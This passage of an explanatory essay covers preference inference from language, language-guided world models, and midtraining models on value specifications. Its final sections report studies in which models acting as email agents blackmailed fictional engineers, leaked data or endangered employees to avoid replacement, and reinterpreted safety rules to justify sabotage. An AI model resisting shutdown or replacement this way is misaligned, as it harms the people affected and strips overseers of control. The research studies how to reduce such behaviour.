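*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applied similar reasoning to sentences that people typed freely. A customer looks at three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The customer could have said "the expensive flight" but named the airline, so the airline is probably what matters to them, and they may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal. An assistant that considered only which flight they wanted might instead conclude that they like expensive JetBlue flights.

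Lin and colleagues model the customer as doing two things at once, pointing to a flight and describing their taste:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ represents the customer's preferences and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability that somebody with those preferences would use the words u to point to the flight they want. P_reward is the probability that they would use those words to describe what they like in general. α measures how nearsighted the customer is, with α = 1 for somebody who cares only about this booking.

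With invented numbers, suppose the customer likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, with equal probability. They want the same flight in either case, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well, so the action term is 0.5 for both hypotheses. Suppose also that when customers describe their taste, JetBlue fans mention JetBlue 90% of the time and fans of expensive flights mention it 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the likelihood of "the JetBlue flight" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if the customer likes JetBlue and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 if they like expensive flights. Hearing that phrase therefore raises the probability that the customer likes JetBlue from 50% to 70%. An assistant that considered only the chosen flight would have stayed at 50%.

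To test this, Lin and colleagues paired crowd workers as customers and assistants. Each customer received random preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. In each of six rounds, the assistant could book a flight or ask for another message. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking for another message lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would be useful in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. The researchers tested their models on the 91 games in which the pairs communicated best, measuring how often the inferred preferences correctly predicted the customer's favourite of three new flights.

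| What the model learns from | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| Only the flight that the words point to | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of taste | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The full model scored 59.1%, which was 6.3 percentage points better than the first method, a relative gain of 12%. Most of that gain came from reading the words as a description of taste, and adding the chosen flight contributed only 1.3 points. Modelling how a speaker chooses words also seems to have helped, since networks that went straight from the words to the preferences scored about 53%. Still, an assistant that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the other five would score roughly as well as the full model.

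Some customers tried to state all their preferences. One ruled out JetBlue, complained about price and stops, and preferred Delta "if affordable". That still doesn't settle how much more the customer would pay for Delta, or whether they would choose a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive one with none. Even messages this detailed left trade-offs ambiguous, although the customers could see the exact weights.

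Choices reveal trade-offs better than words do. Customers kept mentioning the same one or two strong preferences from round to round, while each chosen flight provided some evidence about all eight features. So the words helped most in the first rounds, and the chosen flights became more useful as the game went on. Similarly, the robot studies used words to identify the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

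A harder problem is telling the two uses of language apart. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may mean that the customer prefers JetBlue, or it may just identify a cheap flight that happens to be with JetBlue. The model gave both readings equal weight every time. Using whichever reading worked better in each round would have raised its accuracy to 62.9%.

### Language models as listeners

These results are old and come from small models. Lin and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, and chose among short sentences from their own data. The mushroom listener needed a list of everything the guide might have said. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) identifies the need for such a list as the main obstacle to using these models on open-ended language. To interpret "some", a listener has to know that the speaker could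 have said "all", and outside a game nobody can list the options in advance. The paper proposes using a language model to generate the alternatives and make judgements about them, while keeping an explicit model of the speaker.

Another approach trains the language model itself to infer what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. As *PragReST* (2026) describes it, if the speaker had meant X, they would probably have said Y, and since they said Z instead, X is less likely. The method turns problems of this kind into training data. The model learns first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which it judges its own answers.

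Pragmatic inference also requires a listener to combine evidence over time, and ordinary language models have been bad at this. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simplified version of the flight game in which the model saw only which flights the user chose, with no wording to interpret. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37% throughout, barely better than chance. Most of the other models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, improved little after the first round.

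Training helped a lot, and it mattered what the model imitated. After five rounds, Gemma reached 76% when it had learned to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, but only 61% when it had trained on the users' actual choices. The program is often wrong in early rounds, but its guesses follow from the evidence available at that point. The user's actual choice often doesn't follow from that evidence, so the program's guesses are better examples of how to reason. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and products.

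When real people played the user, the untrained models did well in the first round but did not improve after it. Qiu and colleagues attribute the strong start to common sense, because most people want cheap flights. A language model can therefore appear to have learned a person's preferences when it has only guessed what most people want, and that guess is more likely to be wrong for someone with unusual tastes.

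Models also seem to learn more about a user than they use in their recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from these ratings. The results were generally better than the model's own recommendations. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices. The second version's internal activity contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Replacing this information with the first version's improved the recommendations, but not to the first version's level. So the model trained on users'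 choices had less accurate beliefs about the user, and its recommendations also followed those beliefs less closely.

Benchmarks built on conversations more closely resemble an owner talking to a robot. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether models follow preferences that users express only indirectly. To check that the conversations contain enough evidence, people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about the hidden preferences. Both identified the preferences with high accuracy.

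Inferring what a person wants is harder without a list of possible answers. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on a benchmark where users reveal their tastes through scattered remarks and choices. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 with 32,000 tokens of context and 41.4 with 128,000. A specialized system built on a model with 4 billion parameters scored 62.9 and 51.9, respectively. The smaller system's higher scores suggest that performance depends on how a model searches a long history for clues as well as on its general ability.

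*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested agents on tasks with requirements the user hadn't stated, such as protecting privacy or avoiding irreversible damage. The best model tested, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of the scenarios, and the best open model did so in 27.3%. Stronger models have appeared since. An agent could fail either because it didn't infer a requirement or because it inferred the requirement but didn't act on it, so the scores don't measure inference alone.

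An agent can also apply an inferred preference too broadly. A customer who has always booked cheap flights may want a better one for a honeymoon. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) examines models that apply preferences from earlier conversations even when those preferences are irrelevant or inappropriate. One prompt in the study makes the model decide, before answering, whether to apply or suppress the preference revealed in each past conversation. Like the mushroom listener, the model has to judge the horizon of what was said, meaning whether the speaker meant only this occasion or all later ones too.

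## Changing an agent's world model by describing the world

Unlike "the JetBlue flight," which gives an assistant information about the customer, "the floor is slippery" describes the floor and stays true whatever the speaker wants. A robot that hears it should therefore revise its world model, and then every policy that depends on that model's predictions.

### Why one change affects many policies

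In the slippery-floor example, a robot with a shared world model can rework all m of its policies in simulation from one batch of new data. If it has 20 tasks and relearning each one on the polished floor would take 50 trips, then by Zhang and colleagues' argument the shared model would reduce the total from 1,000 trips to perhaps 50. A description of the floor could reduce it to zero.

This only works if the 50 trips cover what the tasks involve. A robot that has only carried cups won't have learned how a heavy basket slides. The robot also needs computing time to rework its policies, and a mistake in the world model spreads to all 20 policies as easily as a correction does.

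An ordinary world model predicts the next state s, the reward r and whether the task has ended, d, from the history h of everything that has happened so far:

M_θ(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | hₜ)

People can change its predictions by training the network's parameters θ on new recordings, or by putting new recordings into the history. A language-guided world model also takes a manual ℓ, a list of sentences about the environment:

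M_θ(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | hₜ, ℓ)

A person can change the model's predictions by rewriting a sentence in the description of its world. But the network first has to learn what such sentences mean from recordings paired with manuals. So this kind of model still needs observations, though it needs most of them before the environment changes.

### A player that read the manual

Agents could make some use of written advice before modern language models existed. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that played the strategy game Civilization II using the game's official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. Before each move, the program simulated 500 continuations of the game. A neural network picked the sentence that seemed most relevant, such as advice to build cities near rivers, and used its words to judge which actions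 were promising. The network learned to do this from the game score alone.

The program beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps in 53.7% of games. The best version without text won 26.1%, and a version that was given the manual's words in random order won 40.3%. The scrambled manual therefore produced about half of the improvement, probably because the program that processed it had a larger network than the version without text. In full-length games, the program won 65.4% with the manual and 31.5% without.

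The manual helped the program choose actions, but it did not change a world model. The program ran its simulations on copies of the game itself, so it already had perfect predictions of what each action would do. A household robot can't get predictions this way because it has no such copy of the hall.

### Three sentences about a small grid

Zhang and colleagues wanted the text to change what the world model predicts. They used MESSENGER, a game on a 10×10 grid in which a player must fetch a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. The player earns 0.5 points for fetching the message and another point for delivering it. If the player touches the enemy or reaches the goal without the message, the player loses a point and the game ends.

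Each game has three entities, one for each role. An entity has one of twelve identities, such as a mage, a plane or a ferry, and it chases the player, flees or stays still. The manual describes each entity in one sentence, for example that the plane fleeing from the player has the classified report. The wording varies, so the plane may also be called a "jet" or an "airliner".

The model trained on about 101,000 recorded episodes from 1,536 games. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on unfamiliar games at three levels of difficulty:

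- In the easy games, three identities appear together for the first time, but each has the role and movement it had in training.
- In the medium games, the three identities have appeared together before, but each has a new role, a new movement or both.
- In the hard games, the three identities are a new combination and each also has a new role or movement.

A mage that always chased the player during training might flee in a hard game. A model that has learned "mages chase" will get this wrong unless it uses the manual.

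To use it correctly, the model has to connect each sentence to the right entity. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing attention mechanism called EMMA for this. From each sentence n, the network computes a key kₙ, which should capture the words that identify the entity, and a value vₙ, which should capture the words for its role and movement. Each entity c has an identity vector i_c. The mechanism compares this vector with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

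z_c = Σₙ wₙvₙ, where wₙ = exp(i_c · kₙ) / Σⱼ exp(i_c · kⱼ)

Suppose the ferry's vector scores 4 against the sentence about the ferry, 1 against the one about the plane and 0 against the one about the researcher. The weights are then about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the ferry's description comes almost entirely from the right sentence. The model adds that description to the ferry's identity before predicting anything. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can attend to any word in the manual at any point, and its design doesn't require it to match sentences to entities first.

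The table shows how well the models simulated the hard games. The reward column gives the precision of their non-zero reward predictions, which is how often a model was right when it predicted that the player would gain or lose points.

| World model | Error in distance to entities | Reward precision | Precision in predicting the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Standard Transformer | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
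| ChatGPT matches sentences to entities | 2.89 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| New model with EMMA | 1.29 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Perfect parsing of the manual | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The new model came close to the one with perfect parsing. The standard Transformer did as well as the new model in some training runs and as badly as the model without text in others. The ChatGPT version correctly identified all three entities in only 88% of the hard test games. It dates from May 2023, so a current language model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

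### Reviewing a plan before acting

A world model also lets an agent show people what it intends to do. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that starts with a random policy in an unfamiliar game and is not yet allowed to act in it. The agent imagines playing the game and presents the result to a supervisor as a plan. The supervisor can correct the actions, which changes the policy, or describe the game, which changes the world model.

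In the hard games, when a program supplied the corrections step by step, agents averaged −0.21 points with the world model that had no text and 0.62 with the new one, a large difference of 0.83 points. With perfect parsing they averaged 0.91, and a perfect game is worth 1.5. With two other kinds of corrections, the differences between the model without text and the new one were 0.74 and 0.46. Zhang and colleagues report an average reward three to four times higher than without text, but that ratio doesn't fit the first pair of scores, because the score without text is negative.

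The experiment used the game's manual in place of a human supervisor's descriptions, and the manual covered every entity completely and truthfully. Real owners forget things and don't usually describe each object in the house in one sentence. The grid also made the task easier, because the model received each entity's identity and position directly instead of having to find them in an image.

The larger problem is that the experiment compares text with no text, so it doesn't test whether text is better than the same effort spent on observations. The model without text received no information about the new games except their starting positions. Nothing in its input indicated that the mage now fled, so it could only predict that mages would behave as they had in training.

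A fairer test would let the other model watch or play a few of the new games. It might not need many, because a few moves are enough to see which entity is chasing the player. A player who touches one entity after another would know all three roles after at most three games, though it might lose every one. Whether three sentences of description are better than three lost games depends on how much harm losing does, and an agent's mistakes could do serious harm in a house with children and boiling water.

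Another result from Zhang and colleagues comes closer to this test. Given one step of a real game, the new model with the manual predicted the rest better than the model without text did given a third of the game. However, games last at most 32 steps, so a third is at most about ten steps, and the player may not have touched anything by then.

The manual also contains facts about a game, such as which entity is the enemy, and nothing like "be careful with fragile things". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a world model can use descriptions, but it barely tests the claim that observations can't convey complex, abstract intentions.

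### Practising inside the changed model

A year later, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, improved on these scores without expert corrections. Their agents averaged 1.31 points in the easy games, 1.15 in the medium ones and 1.16 in the hard ones, compared with best scores of 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62 for Zhang and colleagues' model.

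The model matches sentences to entities partly by how the entities move. At each step, it takes the dot product of two unit vectors, one pointing from the player to the entity and the other in the direction the entity just moved. The result is 1 if the entity moved directly away from the player and −1 if it moved directly towards the player. The model can therefore match "the ferry chasing you" to the entity whose values have been near −1.

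This worked less well when every training game had the same combination of movements, with one entity chasing, one fleeing and one standing still. Agents won 96.6% of new games with that combination but only 51.6% of games with other combinations. A method with no world model but with a safeguard against coincidences in the training data won 76%. The words for each movement were the same in both tests, so the model had not fully learned to apply them separately.

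The saving across m policies depends on agents improving through practice in a world model that has been given the new description. Nguyen and Lee also tested this, by giving the world model the manual for each unfamiliar game and training the policy on practice games the model generated. In one set of games, where there was little room for improvement, the average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451. In a harder set with five entities, it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, which is within the range of chance. These results give the argument little support, though practice in simulation may work better with more accurate models.

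### Turning written rules into a program

Language models can also write a world model as computer code. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and recordings of five matches. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes the result of each. Every recorded move served as a test, and Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or the attempts ran out. A search algorithm used the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

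This player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. Both players had the same rules and recordings, so the advantage came from turning them into a world model and planning with it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result in Connect Four, where the planning player won 29 games and lost one against the same language model choosing moves directly. The method had trouble with gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still got about a quarter of new moves wrong.

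*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a description with a large amount of experience. Its agents move around small grids and see only part of them. A language model receives a description of the task and ten demonstrations, writes a world model as code, and revises the code when it fits the recordings badly. The agent then plays three episodes. The paper compares it with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model without language, which received the same demonstrations and then played 1,000 episodes. The table shows average rewards.

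| Task | Description, 3 episodes | No description, 3 episodes | DreamerV3, 1,000 episodes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.594 | 0.000 | 0.257 | 0.727 |
| Four rooms | 0.433 | 0.130 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| Corners | 0.582 | 0.384 | 0.680 | 0.865 |
| Unlock | 0.357 | 0.243 | 0.623 | 0.780 |

The first two columns show how much the description helped when the observations were the same, though the scores without a description come from only nine episodes per task. The description raised the score on every task, from 0.11 points on Unlock to 0.59 on Lava. A thousand episodes did better than the description on three of the four tasks, though only slightly on Four rooms. A real robot can't easily play a thousand episodes, so the description would be more practical.

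Some of this benefit comes from the language model's prior knowledge. The grids belong to MiniGrid, a well-known collection. When Six and colleagues replaced the names of the objects with uninformative labels, the model's output still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. Training data includes descriptions of floors in general, but not of a particular owner's hall.

The method also needed its observations. When the language model wrote the program once and never revised it, the agent won 8% of its episodes on Lava, compared with 83% for the full method. Even with the full method, the agent won only 10% when it used Qwen3 14B, a small language model, compared with 87% when it used Claude Opus 4.7.

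### Words and simulated video

Many recent world models predict video, which suits robots with cameras better than a grid does. In most of them, the text is an instruction. The agent in *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reads a request such as "pass the parked van, then stop at the white door" and proposes 128 ways to move. It picks the eight that best fit the words, generates a video of what would happen in each, and chooses a plan partly based on the videos. This resembles plan review, with a program reviewing the plans. On a benchmark covering navigation, robot arms, games and driving, the agent scored 63 out of 100 on new episodes from familiar sources and 51 on unfamiliar sources. The score averages how often it reached the right place and how closely it followed the right path.

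Text can also help a robot keep track of a long task. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model to write down its next subtask and predict future images. The model succeeded in 56.5% of attempts at tasks that require memory, compared with 17.3% without the training on subtasks. But neither system was tested on whether a person can change its predictions by describing the world.

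*WoW* (2025) tests a case closer to the slippery floor. It gave a robot's video model nine altered descriptions of a scene, including one in which the tabletop and gripper were unusually slippery, and the model produced videos to match. These are selected examples, though, and a convincing video of something sliding may still have the physics wrong. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a model can take a command as input and still produce a smooth, realistic video that doesn't follow it. To check whether the video followed the command, researchers have to measure the requested change and the actual change in the same units.

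Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, did this with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which can answer questions in text and generate video. They asked it about bouncing balls, cubes on ramps, pushed cubes and pendulums. It answered all 22 questions correctly in text, but its videos were much less accurate. A cube on a ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.2 should slide, but it stayed still in all eight videos when the prompt stated only the friction. When the prompt also described where the cube should be at each moment, it slid in six of eight.

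The words had much less influence on how far things moved. When the prompt asked for a pendulum to swing 4 times the width of its weight, the median swing was 7 times the width. A pushed cube travelled about 10 times its own width whatever speed the prompt gave, although at the standard speed it should have stopped after about 4 widths. If a robot planned with videos like these, telling it about the floor might make it expect a slip, but it would not learn how slowly to turn.

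### When the description is false

Every manual in Zhang and colleagues' training data was true, so training never rewarded their model for discounting a false one. If a manual swapped the descriptions of the enemy and the message, the agent would probably predict a successful trip and then walk into the enemy. A robot with 20 tasks would make the same mistake in all of them.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested false descriptions. With accurate prompts, the pendulum swung in six or seven of eight videos. When the prompt falsely said that it hung still, it swung in only three. The text side of the same model gave the right answer, but the false sentence still affected the video.

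A world model written as code is easier to check. In Lehrach and colleagues' method, a false rule produces a program that fails its tests because it doesn't reproduce the recorded matches. But the tests catch only mistakes about situations that occur in the recordings.

In one task studied by Six and colleagues, a gripper moves along a row of blocks and stops at the end, but the description omitted that it stops. None of the 780 recorded steps covered this case, so a program in which the gripper reappears at the other end fitted the recordings equally well. Two of ten runs began with that wrong program and kept it through all three episodes. Three more began with a correct program but switched to the wrong rule after gaining experience, and only one of these recovered. Agents solved 95% of the episodes they played with an exact program and earned nothing in the others. The description was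 incomplete rather than false, but the result shows that experience doesn't reliably repair a world model.

*EvoBelief* (2026) proposes that agents built on language models keep a record of their beliefs about the environment, each linked to its evidence. When an outcome contradicts a prediction, the agent forms falsifiable hypotheses about the cause and updates the record. People can read this record, so an owner could see which belief is wrong and correct it.

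Correcting a false description through experience can cause the harm the description was meant to prevent. A robot that wrongly believes the floor is dry may have to drop a cup to find out. Someone who knows the floor is wet could catch the mistake earlier by reviewing the robot's plan, because they would object to a predicted fast turn in which the tea stays in the cup. But an owner who told the robot that the floor was dry, and believes it, would approve the plan.

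## Explaining values to language models during training

A robot's owner can mention the slippery floor on the day it matters, but a company that releases a language model to millions of people has to settle most of the model's values beforehand, usually with examples. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The company then *fine-tunes* the model by training it further on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the company wants.

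Those conversations are demonstrations, and like the mug's path around the laptop, they are consistent with several motives. A model might learn to refuse a dangerous request because the answer could hurt somebody, or because the request contains the word "bomb". The difference goes unnoticed until a user asks a harmless question about bath bombs and the model that learned the second reason refuses to answer.

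Some developers add a stage called *midtraining*, which trains the model on more documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. If the documents explain the reasons for that behaviour, the model may learn the intended motive from the examples.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this idea using preferences about cheese. They wrote two specifications, documents describing how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them as a liking for affordable things and the other as a liking for American things. The researchers generated varied documents discussing each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts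 about cheese.

The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The transcripts were identical, so the difference came from the documents. In terms of Bayes' rule, the transcripts were about equally likely under either motive, and the documents supplied the prior.

A duller explanation is that documents full of praise for American products make a model pro-American on their own, and the cheese has nothing to do with it. Li and colleagues did find that the documents alone had a smaller effect than the documents followed by the cheese transcripts. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six open models, as closely as the published materials allowed, and calculated

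I = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how strongly a model shows the trait, such as a preference for affordable things. In an invented example, a model scores 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.45 with the cheese transcripts and 0.60 with the documents. If the two effects added up, the model would score 0.65 with both. If it scored 0.80 instead, I would be the difference, 0.15, which would mean that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese transcripts.

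Across six models and two values, the effect (I) was clearly positive in six of the twelve results, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Results were also inconsistent within models. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the largest for affordability (0.20) and none for American values. Stated reasons can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but at this scale they do so only some of the time.

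### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns from its emails that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination distorts judgement and why "the ends justify the means" is a bad principle for a model with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which the model answered a single message, with no tools and no hidden threat to discover.

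| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran their own tests of the released models and got similar figures. For Qwen3, though, they measured 14.0% with examples alone and 10.7% with both examples and documents, so most of the benefit came from the examples.

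The documents mainly seem to reduce the number of examples a developer needs. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained with the documents did as well as models trained without them on 10 to 60 times as much example data. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. The difference might reappear on harder tests.

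Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a specification. They started with five rules and wrote three versions of the specification. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

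Explanations and extra, more specific rules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. A model might cite its duty to protect the company as a reason to sabotage its replacement. Models reinterpreted rules this way in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3 when given only the bare rules. The extra rules lowered these rates to 12% and 2%, and the explanations lowered them to 2% and 0%. A rule is probably harder to reinterpret this way when its purpose is written next to it.

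### The same refusals with better reasons

Anthropic has used such methods on its own Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

They first generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do so. The average rate of harmful actions across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

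The researchers then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as one telling the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act openly within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant also declined in these transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%. Since the assistant took the right action in both the old and new transcripts, this is good evidence that the reasons mattered, although the new answers may also have been more careful in other ways.

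Training a model on near-copies of a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour more generally, so Kutasov and colleagues also tried quite different examples, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Almost all of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than without the training.

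The advice experiment compares demonstrations of good reasoning with demonstrations of good behaviour alone. It doesn't compare words with demonstrations, because every transcript is a demonstration made of words. The company's midtraining experiments come closer to teaching by description. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

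It isn't clear that the reasons caused the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was continuing the story the way science fiction usually goes. Stories about decent AIs could change that pattern without explaining anything, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

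### When later training washes the lesson out

Midtraining is useful only if its effects survive the training that follows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harsher test, with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

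On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on good AIs. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the stories end.

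This is evidence against the hope that stories about AIs behaving well are enough to make agents behave well. It is weaker evidence about Li and colleagues' method, in which documents explain a specification and later examples show how to apply it. OpenAI's documents included the AI's reasons for its choice, but they weren't about a specification, and the later training contained no examples of good conduct that they could explain.

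Nobody can yet predict which kinds of later training will weaken the values a model has already learned. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used midtraining to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. Further training on helpfulness weakened that compassion, but further training on code did not.

### A charter for trading ships

Baines and colleagues invented a setting so that they could control everything a model had learned about the values involved. In it, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages in a fictional sea. Under a charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. The charter never mentions money, whereas a clerk who cared about profit would just pick the cheapest crew.

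The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained a control model on unrelated documents, then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. In other versions, 164 of those examples (2%) favoured one motive over the other. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when it later conflicted with profit.

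| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |

With purely ambiguous examples, the documents worked very well, as in the cheese experiment. But 164 examples favouring profit nearly eliminated their effect. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens helped little, and the model followed the charter only 17% of the time. Documents about profit had a somewhat more durable effect. A model trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples and 46% of the time after 164 examples favouring the charter.

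The collapse is partly understandable, because only 164 examples distinguish between the two motives, and all of them favour profit. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. A sensible learner should therefore take the 164 seriously, but it is surprising that the documents did so little to counteract them.

In the control model, which was trained without any documents about the charter, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised the rate from 37% to 77%. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, those examples raised it from 22% to 65%, the same rate that 50 million tokens of documents achieved with ambiguous examples. A few well-chosen examples therefore conveyed this value about as well as the documents did, but to choose them a developer has to know which wrong motive to rule out, and documents don't require that.

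Documents held up better in Li and colleagues' email tests. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones and trained Qwen2.5-32B again. With 2% bad examples, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% for the model with documents, compared with 65% for the model without them. With 20% bad examples, even the model with documents returned to its starting rate of 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

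### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers most want documents to cover situations they can't demonstrate. To test such a case, Baines and colleagues picked two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew and made sure neither decided the answer in any fine-tuning example. The documents still covered all seven rules. This time, every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, and the models learned the other five rules almost perfectly, with or without documents.

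Documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing rules from 19% to 53%, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. That is a real gain for GLM, but not many owners would trust an agent to handle boiling water if it follows a rule only half the time.

Even these gains came partly from worked cases, which appeared in about half of the charter documents. One, for example, was a memo that compares four crews' records and names the right one. The researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general discussion. They report that this reduced the gain "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma 3 27B. This could mean that GLM kept either about 9 or about 25 of the 34 percentage points it had gained.

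In a related experiment, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 65% of the time when trained on the usual mixture of documents and ambiguous examples, compared with 22% for its control model. When the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule, the rate fell to 37%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on these demonstrations, although they were written in words and were part of the documents.

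Fine-tuning can also undo some of what the documents taught. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of its unusual rules and tested them on four others. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other rules in 75% of tests before fine-tuning and 50% after 1,024 examples. For a smaller Gemma model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. Leaving rules out of the examples may have taught the models that those rules were not in use.

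### How much the experiments resemble real training

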